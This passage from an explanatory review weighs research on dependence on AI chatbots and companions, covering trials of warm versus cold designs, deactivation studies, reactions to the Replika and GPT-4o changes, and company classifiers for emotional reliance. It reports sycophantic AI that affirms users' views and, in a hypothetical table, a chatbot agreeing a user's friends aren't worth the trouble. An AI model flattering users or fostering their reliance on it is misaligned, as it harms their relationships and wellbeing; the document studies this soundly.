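3. Odds of 0.340 correspond to a share of 0.340 ÷ 1.340, or 25.4%.
4. The difference is 4.4 percentage points, and 1 ÷ 0.044 is about 23.

So for every 23 people who get a warm AI instead of a cold one, one more shows the pattern. Epidemiologists call this figure the number needed to harm. About six of the 23 would show the pattern with a warm AI, and about five of those six would have shown it with a cold AI too.

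The figure depends heavily on how common the pattern is. If a stricter definition of dependency applied to only 2% of people who used a cold AI, the same odds ratio would give one extra case for about every 183 people. Kirk and colleagues found a larger effect when they compared a warm AI that discussed emotional topics, which is closer to a real companion app, with a cold one that discussed policy. The odds ratio was 1.70 and the number needed to harm was 11.

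The result for warmth alone is also statistically fragile. The team tested only for an increase and got a p value of 0.025. A test for a change in either direction would give about 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. The data are roughly consistent with anything from one extra case per 11 people to almost none.

### Whether sadness at parting measures wanting

The label "dependency" relies on the questionable assumption that sadness is a sign of wanting. Each Friday, participants rated their agreement with a single statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Someone can feel sad when a friend goes home after a visit without any urge to call them back. Wanting in Robinson and Berridge's sense would show more clearly in how often people opened the AI when they weren't paid to.

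Timing is another problem, because the rise in sadness came mainly from the last week, when participants were about to lose the AI for good. A person who felt no sadness for three weeks and a little at the end would count as someone whose wanting had grown. Each participant gave only four ratings, so one bad Friday could also determine whether their trend rose or fell.

The sorting also ignored how much people changed, so a tiny fall in liking and a tiny rise in sadness were enough to put someone among the 23%. Liking fell for 41% of participants and wanting rose for 68%, so if the two were unrelated, 0.41 × 0.68, or 28%, would fit the pattern. The real share was lower because liking and wanting usually moved together. The 23% is therefore a poor estimate of how many people were becoming dependent.

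The comparison between warm and cold AI still holds because both groups faced the same last week and answered the same question. The extra 6 points of sadness therefore came from the AI's design. Sadness at parting is closer to emotional dependence than to wanting, but the trial ended when participants lost access, so it can't show how long the sadness lasted.

Two other results are better evidence of wanting. People who had talked to a warm AI were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single conversation had not had this effect in the second study. At the end, participants could also choose to leave at once or stay, for no extra money, to say goodbye to the AI. After a month, 44% stayed, compared with about 28% of people who had talked to it only once. However, people with warm models were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones, and some of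 those who stayed were probably just being polite.

### A trial in which the design made no difference

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also reports a four-week trial, but none of the designs tested significantly affected loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or open).

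Participants who used ChatGPT for longer did worse on all four measures. But they chose how long to talk, so this finding has the same weakness as a survey, even though it comes from a randomised trial. Fang and colleagues adjusted for people's scores at the start, which rules out the simplest form of reverse causation, but a participant could still have lost his job in the second week, felt lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. The starting scores for dependence and problematic use were also taken after a week of use, so they already included any early effect.

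An earlier version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), reported small effects of the design. After adjustment for time spent, people who used either voice appeared less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. This adjustment is risky because the mode affected how long people talked, which averaged 4.4 minutes a day by text and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Someone who typed for ten minutes a day was therefore more unusually keen than someone who spoke to the engaging voice for as long, and comparing the two can make voice look protective when it has no effect. The revised abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

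### Why the two trials differ

Kirk and colleagues tested a wider range of designs, from a chatty model that tried to be a friend to one that avoided any personal connection. Everyone in the other trial used some version of ChatGPT. If an ordinary ChatGPT already encourages attachment, switching it from text to voice may add little.

The trials also measured different things. Fang and colleagues used an emotional dependence scale that covers distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot. The average starting score was 1.45 on this 1-to-5 scale, so most people reported almost no emotional dependence. The sadness question could detect a much milder feeling. A participant who was a little sorry to finish might move a slider from 35 to 45 and still report not needing the AI.

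Sample size probably explains less. The MIT trial was half as large, but it still had more than 300 people in each mode, enough to detect a fairly small difference.

Neither trial found that the design changed how lonely people were after four weeks. Kirk and colleagues report that emotional topics affected reliance, sharing and feeling understood, which the MIT team's dependence scale did not measure. The results are compatible if warmth produces mild attachment in many people but rarely severe dependence within a month.

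### Effects on human relationships

A chatbot could also make people dependent indirectly, by making their friends seem less rewarding. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,364 Americans over three weeks. One group discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic AI that affirmed their views. The second group had a neutral AI, the third had one that challenged them, and the fourth had no AI.

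People who used the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. They also became nearly as inclined to seek advice from the AI as from friends and family. They did not spend less time with other people, so any change was in how they felt about that time. Satisfaction fell mainly where the AI made people feel almost as understood as their friends did.

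This is good evidence that a design can cause a change that might lead to dependence, though the difference is small and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. Users may not avoid such a design. When 500 other people tried all three styles without labels, 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic AI, often because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

Other trials have had less worrying results. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found no significant effect on people's social health or relationships over 21 days. Participants who saw the chatbot as more human reported larger effects on their relationships. But the researchers had not assigned how human it seemed, so people already disposed to be affected may have been more likely to see it as human.

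A trial's result also depends on what it compares the chatbot with, because a companion can be better than nothing and still be worse than a new acquaintance. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes one experiment in which texting a companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen person did. The people in the human group had briefly met face to face first, which may have helped them.

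### Studies that follow people for a year

Emotional dependence might take longer than a month to develop. Nobody has yet randomised people to companion apps for a year, so the evidence on longer periods comes from repeated surveys. Unlike a single survey, these can show whether emotional need or AI use came first.

Folk and Dunn surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months (*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, 2026). Of the 2,149 participants, 979 completed all four surveys (Hedrih, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2026). At any one time, 26–30% were using chatbots for social purposes, such as conversation or advice about their lives.

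The direction of the link depended on how the researchers measured loneliness:

| Measure | Did loneliness predict more chatbot use later? | Did chatbot use predict more loneliness later? |
|---|---|---|
| One question about emotional isolation | Yes | Yes |
| A broader measure of social connection | Yes | No |

Loneliness predicted later chatbot use on both measures, so this study gives more support to the idea that chatbots attract people in need than to the idea that they make people lonely. The first row suggests a cycle in which lonely people turn to chatbots and then become lonelier, but the broader and more stable measure showed no such cycle. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

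Even a clear sequence wouldn't prove causation, because a slowly developing depression might lead someone to a chatbot in March and make them withdraw from friends by July. The researchers asked about upheavals such as breakups and moving house, and these were not followed by more chatbot use. But people can become depressed without any such event.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the team that ran the Character.AI survey, reports a survey of 1,182 users, 439 of whom responded again about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship a year later, even after accounting for their original reason for using them. Some people may therefore become attached without having sought company. If so, screening out lonely people at sign-up would miss them.

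The paper's subtitle says that sustained companionship "predicts" lower wellbeing, which is stronger than the evidence supports. Chatbot use at the start had no significant direct link with wellbeing a year later. The link was indirect. People who used chatbots more at the start also used them more a year later, and people who used them more a year later had lower wellbeing at that time. Later use and later wellbeing were measured in the same survey, so lower wellbeing could again have caused the heavier use. The indirect link was also tiny. For intensity of use, it would move an average person from the 50th percentile of wellbeing to about the 49th.

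The proposed explanation, that chatbots displace other people, has the same problem. Heavier users spent less time with others in person, and this accounted for much of their lower wellbeing. But the team measured time with others only in the second survey, so chatbot use may have reduced time with friends, or people with few friends left may have kept using chatbots.

Dropout makes the result even harder to interpret. Only 37% of participants returned, and most of the dropout was due to people leaving the recruitment platform. People who had used chatbots intensively and people with higher wellbeing were both less likely to return. If intensive users with high wellbeing were the most likely to drop out, that could help explain why intensive use was associated with higher wellbeing in the team's first survey and lower wellbeing in this one. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction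 for dropout, but it can't fully make up for missing information about the people who left.

### A trial that would settle the question

A decisive trial would recruit lonely and non-lonely people who had never used a companion app, and measure their loneliness, sleep and social lives at the start. It would then randomly assign them to a warm companion, an equally capable but plainer one, or none. Those given an app would use it as much as they liked for at least six months. If the lonelier people in each app group used it more, that would show that companion apps attract people in need. If people given the warm companion used it more or were more distressed than those given the plainer one, that would show that its warmth was a cause.

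The researchers would then take the app away from a randomly chosen half of its users. Suppose they measured distress a month later on a scale from 0 to 100 and got these invented results:

| Group | Distress |
|---|---|
| Never had an app | 40 |
| Plain version, taken away | 42 |
| Warm version, taken away | 47 |
| Warm version, kept | 38 |

People who lost the warm version would be 7 points worse off than if they had never had it, and this difference is dependence. People who lost the plain version would be 2 points worse off, so the other 5 points would be induced dependence, meaning dependence caused by the warmer design. The last row shows that the warm version also helped people while they had it. Without the group that never had an app, researchers would see only that losing the warm version raised distress by 9 points, and would wrongly count the lost benefit as dependence.

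Studies have already used parts of this design. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned people different styles of AI and included a group without AI. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), described in the next section, reports a trial that took AI away from randomly chosen users. A trial of the full design would need about 1,450 people in each group, compared with the roughly 800 Kirk and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the 4.4 percentage points they reported.

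Some people in the group without an app would probably download one anyway. Researchers would still have to count them in their original group, because moving them would bring back the problem of lonely people choosing chatbots. Giving a lonely person a companion for six months and then removing it could hurt them badly, so the researchers would also need to warn participants at the start and restore access for anyone who became seriously distressed. Restoring access would make the harm from losing the app look smaller than it was, so the researchers should report how many people had their access restored.

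## What happens when people lose access

Dependence is a cost that appears when someone loses a system, so the most direct way to test for it is to take the system away. Questionnaires only show how people expect to cope. The five views of dependence predict different results:

| View | Prediction when access ends |
|---|---|
| Addiction | People crave the system, feel irritable or low, and go back to it even though they want to stop |
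| Prescribing | Some people feel worse within days and then recover, and those who cut down gradually have an easier time |
| Self-control | People who used the system more than they wanted to feel relieved |
| Skill loss | People may feel fine, but they work less well than if they had never used it |
| Critics | Most people find the loss annoying and adapt |

Several of these could be true of one person. A programmer might sleep better without her assistant and also write worse code.

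Removing a system also takes away any benefits it provided. The main studies of removal have no comparison group of similar people who never had the system, so they can't fully separate the loss of those benefits from dependence.

### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* reports the best trial so far of removing people's access to AI assistants. Zhao, Wang and colleagues ran it between May and July 2026 with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 participants to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319, the control group, to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the team checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

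Most participants treated ChatGPT as a tool. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only about 3% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection.

The table compares changes in the two groups, measured in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Two weeks without AI, compared with one day | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
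| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | No |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | No, but the gap grew significantly over the two weeks |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | No |
| Loneliness two weeks after the trial | −0.16 | Yes |

A fall of 0.10 would move a person at the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. Participants' emotional state and general wellbeing did not change significantly.

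The team asked people how long they worked and what kind of work they did, but didn't measure how much they finished or how good their work was. The result for working time therefore doesn't show that people worked as well without AI, so the trial tests emotional dependence much better than practical dependence.

### Displacement rather than withdrawal

If these users had gone through withdrawal, they should have felt worse soon after stopping and then recovered. On average they felt no worse, and they saw more of other people. This fits displacement better. For example, a woman who asks ChatGPT for a curry recipe instead of ringing her mother might ring her mother once she loses access.

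In about 8% of the written responses from the two-week group, people said they had turned to friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. In 19%, they described seeking more contact with others. But in 42%, they reported little or no change in their social lives, so the average improvement probably came from a minority.

Zhao and colleagues also found that people who were socialising more after a week tended to be less lonely at the end. This is only suggestive, since socialising wasn't randomly assigned. Loneliness fell more among people who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer, but how many minutes they used it each day made no difference. This may be because AI gradually becomes part of people's routines, or because early adopters differ from people who joined later.

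However, withdrawal can be missed in an average. A few people may have been miserable for the two weeks while others enjoyed them, and two bad days at the start would barely affect the average.

### Who the trial left out

The trial is least informative about the people who would suffer most without AI, because it admitted only those willing to stop using it for $40 a week. Suppose that, without AI, 90 of every 100 users would become 0.15 standard deviations less lonely and the other 10 would become a full standard deviation lonelier. Average loneliness across all 100 would fall by only 0.035 standard deviations. If the 10 refused to take part, a trial of the other 90 would show a fall of 0.15 and include no one who would be harmed by losing access.

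Some people clearly struggle to stop. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, analysed posts from two Reddit forums about harm from AI, one of them devoted to chatbot addiction. They classed 176 posts as mainly about addiction, dependence or the displacement of relationships, and another 153 as mainly about relapse, recovery and support. Some of these users might gladly have joined the trial because they want to stop. But a sample of mostly practical users would contain few of them, and forum posts can't show how many there are.

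Dropout is another weakness. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the control group. Money may explain the gap, since people earned an $80 bonus for two weeks without AI and $5.71 for one day. The team got similar results after reweighting the data for dropout, but this can't correct for unmeasured differences. The bonus might also have influenced people's answers, because people paid $80 to give up AI may be inclined to think the break did them good.

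In the two-week group, 214 of the 263 people who finished (81%) complied fully. The rest used AI at least once, which probably made the measured effects smaller. The compliance figures don't show whether a lapse came from craving or just from a deadline.

Two weeks after the trial, the two-week group said they were using AI less than the control group, but logs from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference in messages, sessions or time. The lasting fall in loneliness may therefore have come from something other than lighter use, such as revived friendships. It could also partly reflect who answered the follow-up, since 183 of the original 625 people did not.

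OpenAI helped pay participants through a research grant but had no role in the study's design or analysis.

### Replika and GPT-4o

People sometimes lose an AI companion they would never volunteer to give up. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexually inappropriate content. The company removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere, without warning. Companions that used to flirt now replied "let's change the subject". Seven weeks later, the company let people who had joined before February restore the old version.

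*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to 141 a day after it. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, but these were still fewer than 1% of posts after the update. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that their software had labelled as sad, and found that 40 linked the sadness to losing the companion entirely.

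A general-purpose chatbot provoked a similar reaction. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT and cut off most users' access to the older model. Thousands protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option, then scheduled its final shutdown for 13 February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*. Huiqian Lai studied 1,482 posts from the protest and found that people grieved for the model much as they might for a friend who had died, and that some objected because they relied on it for practical tasks.

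A later study by De Freitas and colleagues covered both events. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on Replika's forum and from 20% to 33% on ChatGPT's. The smaller rise for ChatGPT makes sense because fewer of its users treat it as a partner, and because OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in advance, whereas Replika's users had no notice.

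*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examined whether these cases were typical. It compiled 30 occasions between 2023 and 2026 when a company changed or withdrew an AI companion, and analysed the 19 with enough Reddit data, using about 7 million posts and comments. After an average event, the odds that a post or comment expressed anxiety immediately rose by 10%, and the odds that it expressed stress rose by 6%. If 20 posts in every 1,000 had expressed anxiety before, about 22 would do so afterwards. Suicidal language also appeared to rise by 11.5%, but the uncertainty range includes no change.

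Changes that removed something central to the relationship produced about a 46% larger increase in the odds of suicidal language than milder changes did. This finding is useful because a company can judge in advance whether it is about to make such a change.

All these figures describe posts rather than people, so they may overrepresent the most upset users, who may post ten times a day after a companion changes while contented users post nothing. Software labelled most of the posts, and it can't diagnose depression. Do and colleagues generally counted a change as a disruption only if users had complained about it or lost access altogether, so their results don't show what a typical software update does. There is good evidence that some people suffer when a companion changes, but weak evidence on how many do and for how long.

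### Grief and withdrawal

Mourning a companion is different from going through withdrawal. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, a framework for ending AI mental health support (Kelly, Moore and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes between grief over a lost relationship, reliance on an AI for daily coping, and use that resembles addiction. One way to tell people's reactions apart is to ask what would relieve their distress.

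| Reaction | What the person misses | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a benefit | Company, advice or practical help | Any equally good source of it |
| Grief | One particular companion | Time, support and a chance to say goodbye; a replacement does little |
| Withdrawal | An effect to which the person had adapted | Using the system or a close substitute again, or waiting for the symptoms to pass |

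When users lost GPT-4o, they got another capable chatbot, GPT-5, the same day. This makes the loss a rough test of whether they were grieving for GPT-4o or had only adapted to having a chatbot. If they had only adapted, GPT-5 should have satisfied them, but many were still upset, which suggests grief. However, GPT-5 was reportedly colder and less flattering, so some may have missed warmth in general more than GPT-4o itself.

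An experiment by De Freitas and colleagues offers more evidence that people mourn the relationship. They asked 302 users of companion apps to imagine an update and rate from 0 to 100 how much they would mourn their old companion. People who imagined no change averaged 14, and those who imagined better language skills averaged 21. Others imagined that the companion could now talk to more than 8,000 other users at once and be in love with over 600 of them. They averaged 40, although they agreed that the new version was technically more capable. But the participants only imagined the loss, and people often misjudge how they will feel.

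*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It proposes that people recognise a companion by certain distinctive traits. When an update changes several of these at once, they may feel that the companion has gone, even though the app still opens and has their name stored.

Grief over losing an AI companion counts as dependence, because someone who had never used one wouldn't feel it. But it isn't evidence of addiction or proof that the relationship was harmful.

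The evidence for withdrawal is much weaker. In Shen and colleagues' study, some Reddit users who called themselves addicted described withdrawal, but they did so from memory and in their own words. In Do and colleagues' data, stress rose and then declined slightly each day, which could mean that withdrawal was passing, grief was easing or upset people were leaving the forum. To identify withdrawal, researchers would have to follow the same people day by day after they stopped using the system.

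Losing a companion may be harder to bear when people are unsure whether the loss is final. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) closely analysed about 800 posts on lost companions. People who thought they could get the companion back often kept trying, for instance by feeding old conversations into a new chatbot. One wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain". People who considered the loss permanent tended to look back on the relationship and move on. The study can't establish whether these beliefs caused the different responses, since the most attached people may be the least able to accept that a companion has gone.

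### Character.AI's bankruptcy and sale

Character.AI users have both lost access and faced the threat of losing it. The company barred under-18s from open-ended chat in November 2025, after the suicide of a 14-year-old user and the legal pressure that followed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call the ban much needed, but several users described it as "absolute hell".

Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). On 2 December it announced that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for its app, brand and AI models, and that the service would keep running (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The sale still needs court approval. Adult users have kept their companions so far, but they had no say in the choice of buyer.

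Dependent users may also have to choose between keeping a companion and protecting their privacy. *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Dupré, 2026) reports that a company sought to sell account details and chat logs from about 21 million users, over the objections of 42 state attorneys general. A woman who distrusts the new owner might want to delete two years of intimate conversations. If deleting them means losing the character she talks to every night, her dependence gives the buyer power over her that it would not have over a casual user.

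Bankruptcies are not unusual in this market. Of the 30 disruptions that Do and colleagues compiled, 11 had commercial or organisational causes, such as the closure of the company behind Moxie, a robot for children, after a funding round collapsed. Half were related to safety or regulation. Rules meant to protect users can therefore take their companions away, as happened with the personas on Doubao and Qwen.

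### Outages, Italy's ban and four days without a chatbot

Losing a work assistant can reveal practical dependence, though it rarely causes grief. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea, most of them students, to go without chatbots for four working days and keep a diary. Tasks took longer than the participants expected, and some put work off until the study ended. Others accepted lower standards, including one who stopped polishing her English emails to her professor.

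Several also found that they understood their work better and felt it was more their own. Some who had avoided asking others for help, for fear of being a nuisance, found people's answers more useful than a chatbot's. This matches the extra contact in the American trial, although a study of ten people without a control group can't establish an effect.

The diary study also shows how selection can hide dependence. One student said she would not have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and didn't think she could. People who feel that way about all their work are unlikely to volunteer for any study that takes the tool away.

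An outage cuts off people's access whether or not they want to stop. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) used ChatGPT outages to study investors in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* Stock trading fell during the outages, and fell further for companies that had released news just before or during one, according to Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025). WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes related research in which small investors' trades stopped tracking AI assessments of the market when ChatGPT was down.

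These results are strong evidence that investors rely on ChatGPT, but they don't show dependence. During an outage, an investor who reads company news with ChatGPT may sensibly wait an hour for it to come back. To show dependence, researchers would have to find that she traded less, or worse, during the outage than she would have if she had never used ChatGPT.

Italy's ban on ChatGPT in April 2023 lasted longer. Two studies compared programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, before and after it:

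| Study | Overall finding | Who was most affected |
|---|---|---|
| *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) | No systematic effect on total activity among users affiliated with an organisation, but a brief fall in software releases | People with older accounts or few followers |
| *Beyond Code* (2025) | A 15.2% fall in productivity among novices, and no significant change among others | People with newer accounts |

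The studies used different measures of output and disagree about whether newer or older users suffered more, so they provide only weak evidence about who depends on AI. In *Beyond Code*, the novices' productivity had still not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. If losing ChatGPT had been the only cause, their productivity should have recovered when access returned. The ban may have disrupted their routines, or something else may have changed in Italy at the same time.

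ChatGPT was also only four months old when the ban began, so few people had lost skills or rebuilt their work around it. A similar ban now could have a much larger effect. But comparing the affected country with countries that kept ChatGPT would still mix the effects of dependence with those of losing a useful tool. Comparing former users' unaided skill with that of people who never had AI separates the two better.

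### Gentler endings

Companies have usually done little to help people through a loss. In 22 of the 30 disruptions compiled by Do and colleagues, the company offered no practical support, such as a way to export conversations, temporary access to the old version or a chance to say goodbye. In 20, the company didn't give users adequate warning.

Support seems to help. The immediate increase in the odds of lonely language was about 49% larger when companies offered no support than when they did. That estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 7% to 108%, and companies that offer support may also treat their users better in other ways. Advance warning had no clear immediate effect in these data. However, Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which warning people before an AI interaction ended reduced their sense of loss, especially if they were strongly attached.

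Researchers have proposed several ways to end a service:

- Kelly and colleagues recommend tapering where possible, with longer tapering and referral to human help for people at high risk, such as those with suicidal thoughts. If a service must stop suddenly, it should at least explain why, acknowledge that distress is reasonable and help the person plan how to cope. They would prefer some form of continued access to even the best-planned ending.
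- Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest companions with a lifespan that users know from the start, and activities that help people apply what they have practised to human relationships. A summary on OpenAI's forum, *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, adds that they recommend readable chat exports and a review of psychological effects before major updates.
- Do and colleagues would have companies check before each change whether it removes something that sustains the relationship, and keep the old version available for a while if it does.

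Another option is to let people return to the old version. De Freitas and colleagues asked about 160 companion users to imagine that an update had made their companion cold. Average mourning was 51 out of 100 when users couldn't go back and 39 when they could. This seems to conflict with the finding that people who believe a loss is reversible get stuck trying to undo it. The difference may be that a button that restores the companion ends the loss, while a vague hope keeps people searching for a way to undo it. Companies should therefore either offer a working way to restore the old version or say plainly that there isn't one.

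Nobody has shown that tapering works for AI companions. The best evidence for gradual exit comes from medicines, where a smaller dose is still the same drug. A companion that becomes a little colder each week would repeat the change that people in this experiment mourned. Shorter or less frequent conversations with an unchanged companion would be a safer way to taper and leave the person more time for other people. A struggling company may not be able to pay for months of this, so a legal duty to wind services down gradually would work only if companies had to set money aside in advance.

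### A better removal study

A better trial would recruit people who use AI companions or assistants heavily and ask each the least they would accept to stop for a month. It would then pay enough to include those who asked for $500 as well as those who asked for $40, and report their results separately. Participants in every group would get the same payment for completing the surveys, so that money could not explain differences in mood or dropout.

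Researchers would randomly assign participants to one of four groups:

1. keep using the system as usual;
2. stop at once;
3. cut down over four weeks and then stop;
4. switch to an equally capable AI with an unfamiliar personality.

For the first two weeks, participants would report daily on their cravings, sleep, mood and contact with other people. They would also do a regular set of tasks without AI. The researchers would follow them for six months, using both logs and surveys to check whether they returned to AI.

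If people who stopped abruptly felt worse for a week and then recovered, and those who cut down gradually had milder symptoms, that would suggest withdrawal. Lasting sadness in people who had switched to an unfamiliar AI would suggest grief for the old one. If contact with friends rose steadily and mood stayed level, a better explanation would be that using the AI had displaced time with friends. A comparison with similar people who had never used such a system would help separate dependence from lost benefits, though the evidence would be weaker because people would not have been randomly assigned to that group.

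The people most likely to show serious dependence are also the most likely to suffer in a trial that removes access. Researchers should exclude anyone at immediate risk of suicide, check on the others regularly, and be ready to restore access, as in the companion-app trial proposed earlier.

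## What companies can measure from conversations and model tests

A trial that takes an AI system away can include only a few hundred volunteers. The company behind the system has conversations from millions of users, including people who would never join such a trial. But it usually can't observe people after they leave, so it knows very little about how they manage without the product.

Companies can measure how much people use a product, whether their messages contain signs of dependence, and whether the model's replies encourage dependence, but these are all indirect measures of harm.

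| What the company measures | Example | Why it doesn't prove harm |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of use | A man opens a chatbot 40 times a week | He may be learning Spanish |
| Signs of dependence in his messages | He writes that he prefers the chatbot to his friends | He may be joking, writing fiction or having a bad evening |
| Replies that encourage dependence | The chatbot agrees that his friends aren't worth the trouble | He may ignore it and go out with them anyway |

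Most harm from dependence happens outside the chat. A user loses sleep, misses a shift or stops answering a friend's calls, and the company finds out only if he mentions it. A company looking for emotional attachment would also overlook Ines, the tax adviser, even though she would be one of its heaviest users.

### OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes a taxonomy of emotional reliance, a detailed guide to what worrying conversations look like and how the model should respond. The guide separates healthy engagement from patterns such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week, or 150,000 per 100 million, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, as did 0.03%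 of messages.

The two figures suggest that these users mostly write about other things. About a fifth of their messages show attachment (0.03 ÷ 0.15) if they send as many messages as the average user, and about 4% do if they send five times as many.

A weekly figure can't show how many people are affected over a longer period. A weekly figure of 0.15% would mean 0.15% over a year if the same people showed signs of attachment every week, but 7.8% if different people did so each week. A clinician would worry more about the first pattern, because many people rely on something for a week after a breakup and then stop.

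### Why most flagged users could be false alarms

OpenAI acknowledges that its search for rare signs of distress has the same problem as the questionnaires described earlier: false alarms can outnumber real cases. Suppose that 0.15% of users really are unusually attached. A classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories, finds 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99.5% of everyone else (its specificity). Both accuracy figures are assumptions. Among 100,000 users, the results would be:

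| | Unusually attached | Not unusually attached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 135 | 499 | 634 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 99,351 | 99,366 |
| Total | 150 | 99,850 | 100,000 |

Only 135 of the 634 users the classifier flags, about one in five, are true cases. It flags 0.63% of all users, four times the share who are true cases.

OpenAI gave no error rates with its estimate, so it is hard to know how close 0.15% is to the truth. If it is simply the share of users that a classifier flagged, the specificity must be at least 99.85%. With a lower specificity, false alarms alone would exceed 0.15% even if nobody were attached. A standard correction gives the true share:

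true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

If a test flags 0.15% of users as attached and detects 90% of those who are, the true share would be 0.167% with no false alarms. Even one false alarm per thousand unattached users would cut that estimate by two thirds, to (0.15 − 0.1) ÷ (90 − 0.1), or about 0.056%.

A company could wait until the classifier has flagged someone in two separate weeks. If the classifier's mistakes were independent from week to week, about 98% of the people flagged twice would be true cases. But the mistakes often won't be independent. For example, a novelist who drafts love scenes with ChatGPT may trigger the same false alarm every week.

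As with the questionnaires, the harm a false alarm does depends on what happens next. Being wrong in four of every five cases would be far too often to justify restricting accounts. Staff may also not be able to check every flagged conversation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages.

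### How conversation classifiers work

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI and MIT, describes 25 classifiers, each a question that a language model answers about a conversation. Five are broad and cover loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, problematic use and possible dependence on the chatbot for emotional support. If a broad classifier gives a positive result, the model then answers the narrower questions linked to it. Twelve of the narrower questions concern the user's messages, such as whether they express affection. Six concern the assistant's messages, such as whether it calls the user "honey", and two concern an exchange between them.

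The team ran the classifiers on more than 3 million conversations, using transcripts from ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. They compared "power users", who had ranked among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day, with a random sample of its users. No human read the conversations, and the researchers kept only the classifiers' labels, linked to an internal user ID.

Power users triggered every classifier more often than the random sample did. But among about 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The signs were concentrated in the top tenth, and a few people triggered a classifier in more than half of their conversations. Heavy use is therefore a poor way to identify emotionally dependent people, and an average across all users would hide them.

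The researchers also surveyed users through a pop-up on ChatGPT's website and received 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from power users. Power users and other respondents gave broadly similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to say that a change in its voice or personality would distress them, but only a minority in either group considered it a friend.

The team could compare survey answers with conversations for about 400 people. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often, and more of their conversations contained affection or requests for support. This is good evidence that the labels detect something users would recognise themselves, but weaker evidence that they detect dependence, since people can call a chatbot a friend and manage well without it.

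Phang and colleagues present the classifiers as a way to describe patterns across many users, and expect them to misclassify some individual conversations. A classifier that checks every message is especially error-prone on long conversations. If it wrongly flags 1% of messages, it will wrongly flag about 40% of 50-message conversations. For the main analysis, the team avoided this by classifying each conversation as a whole.

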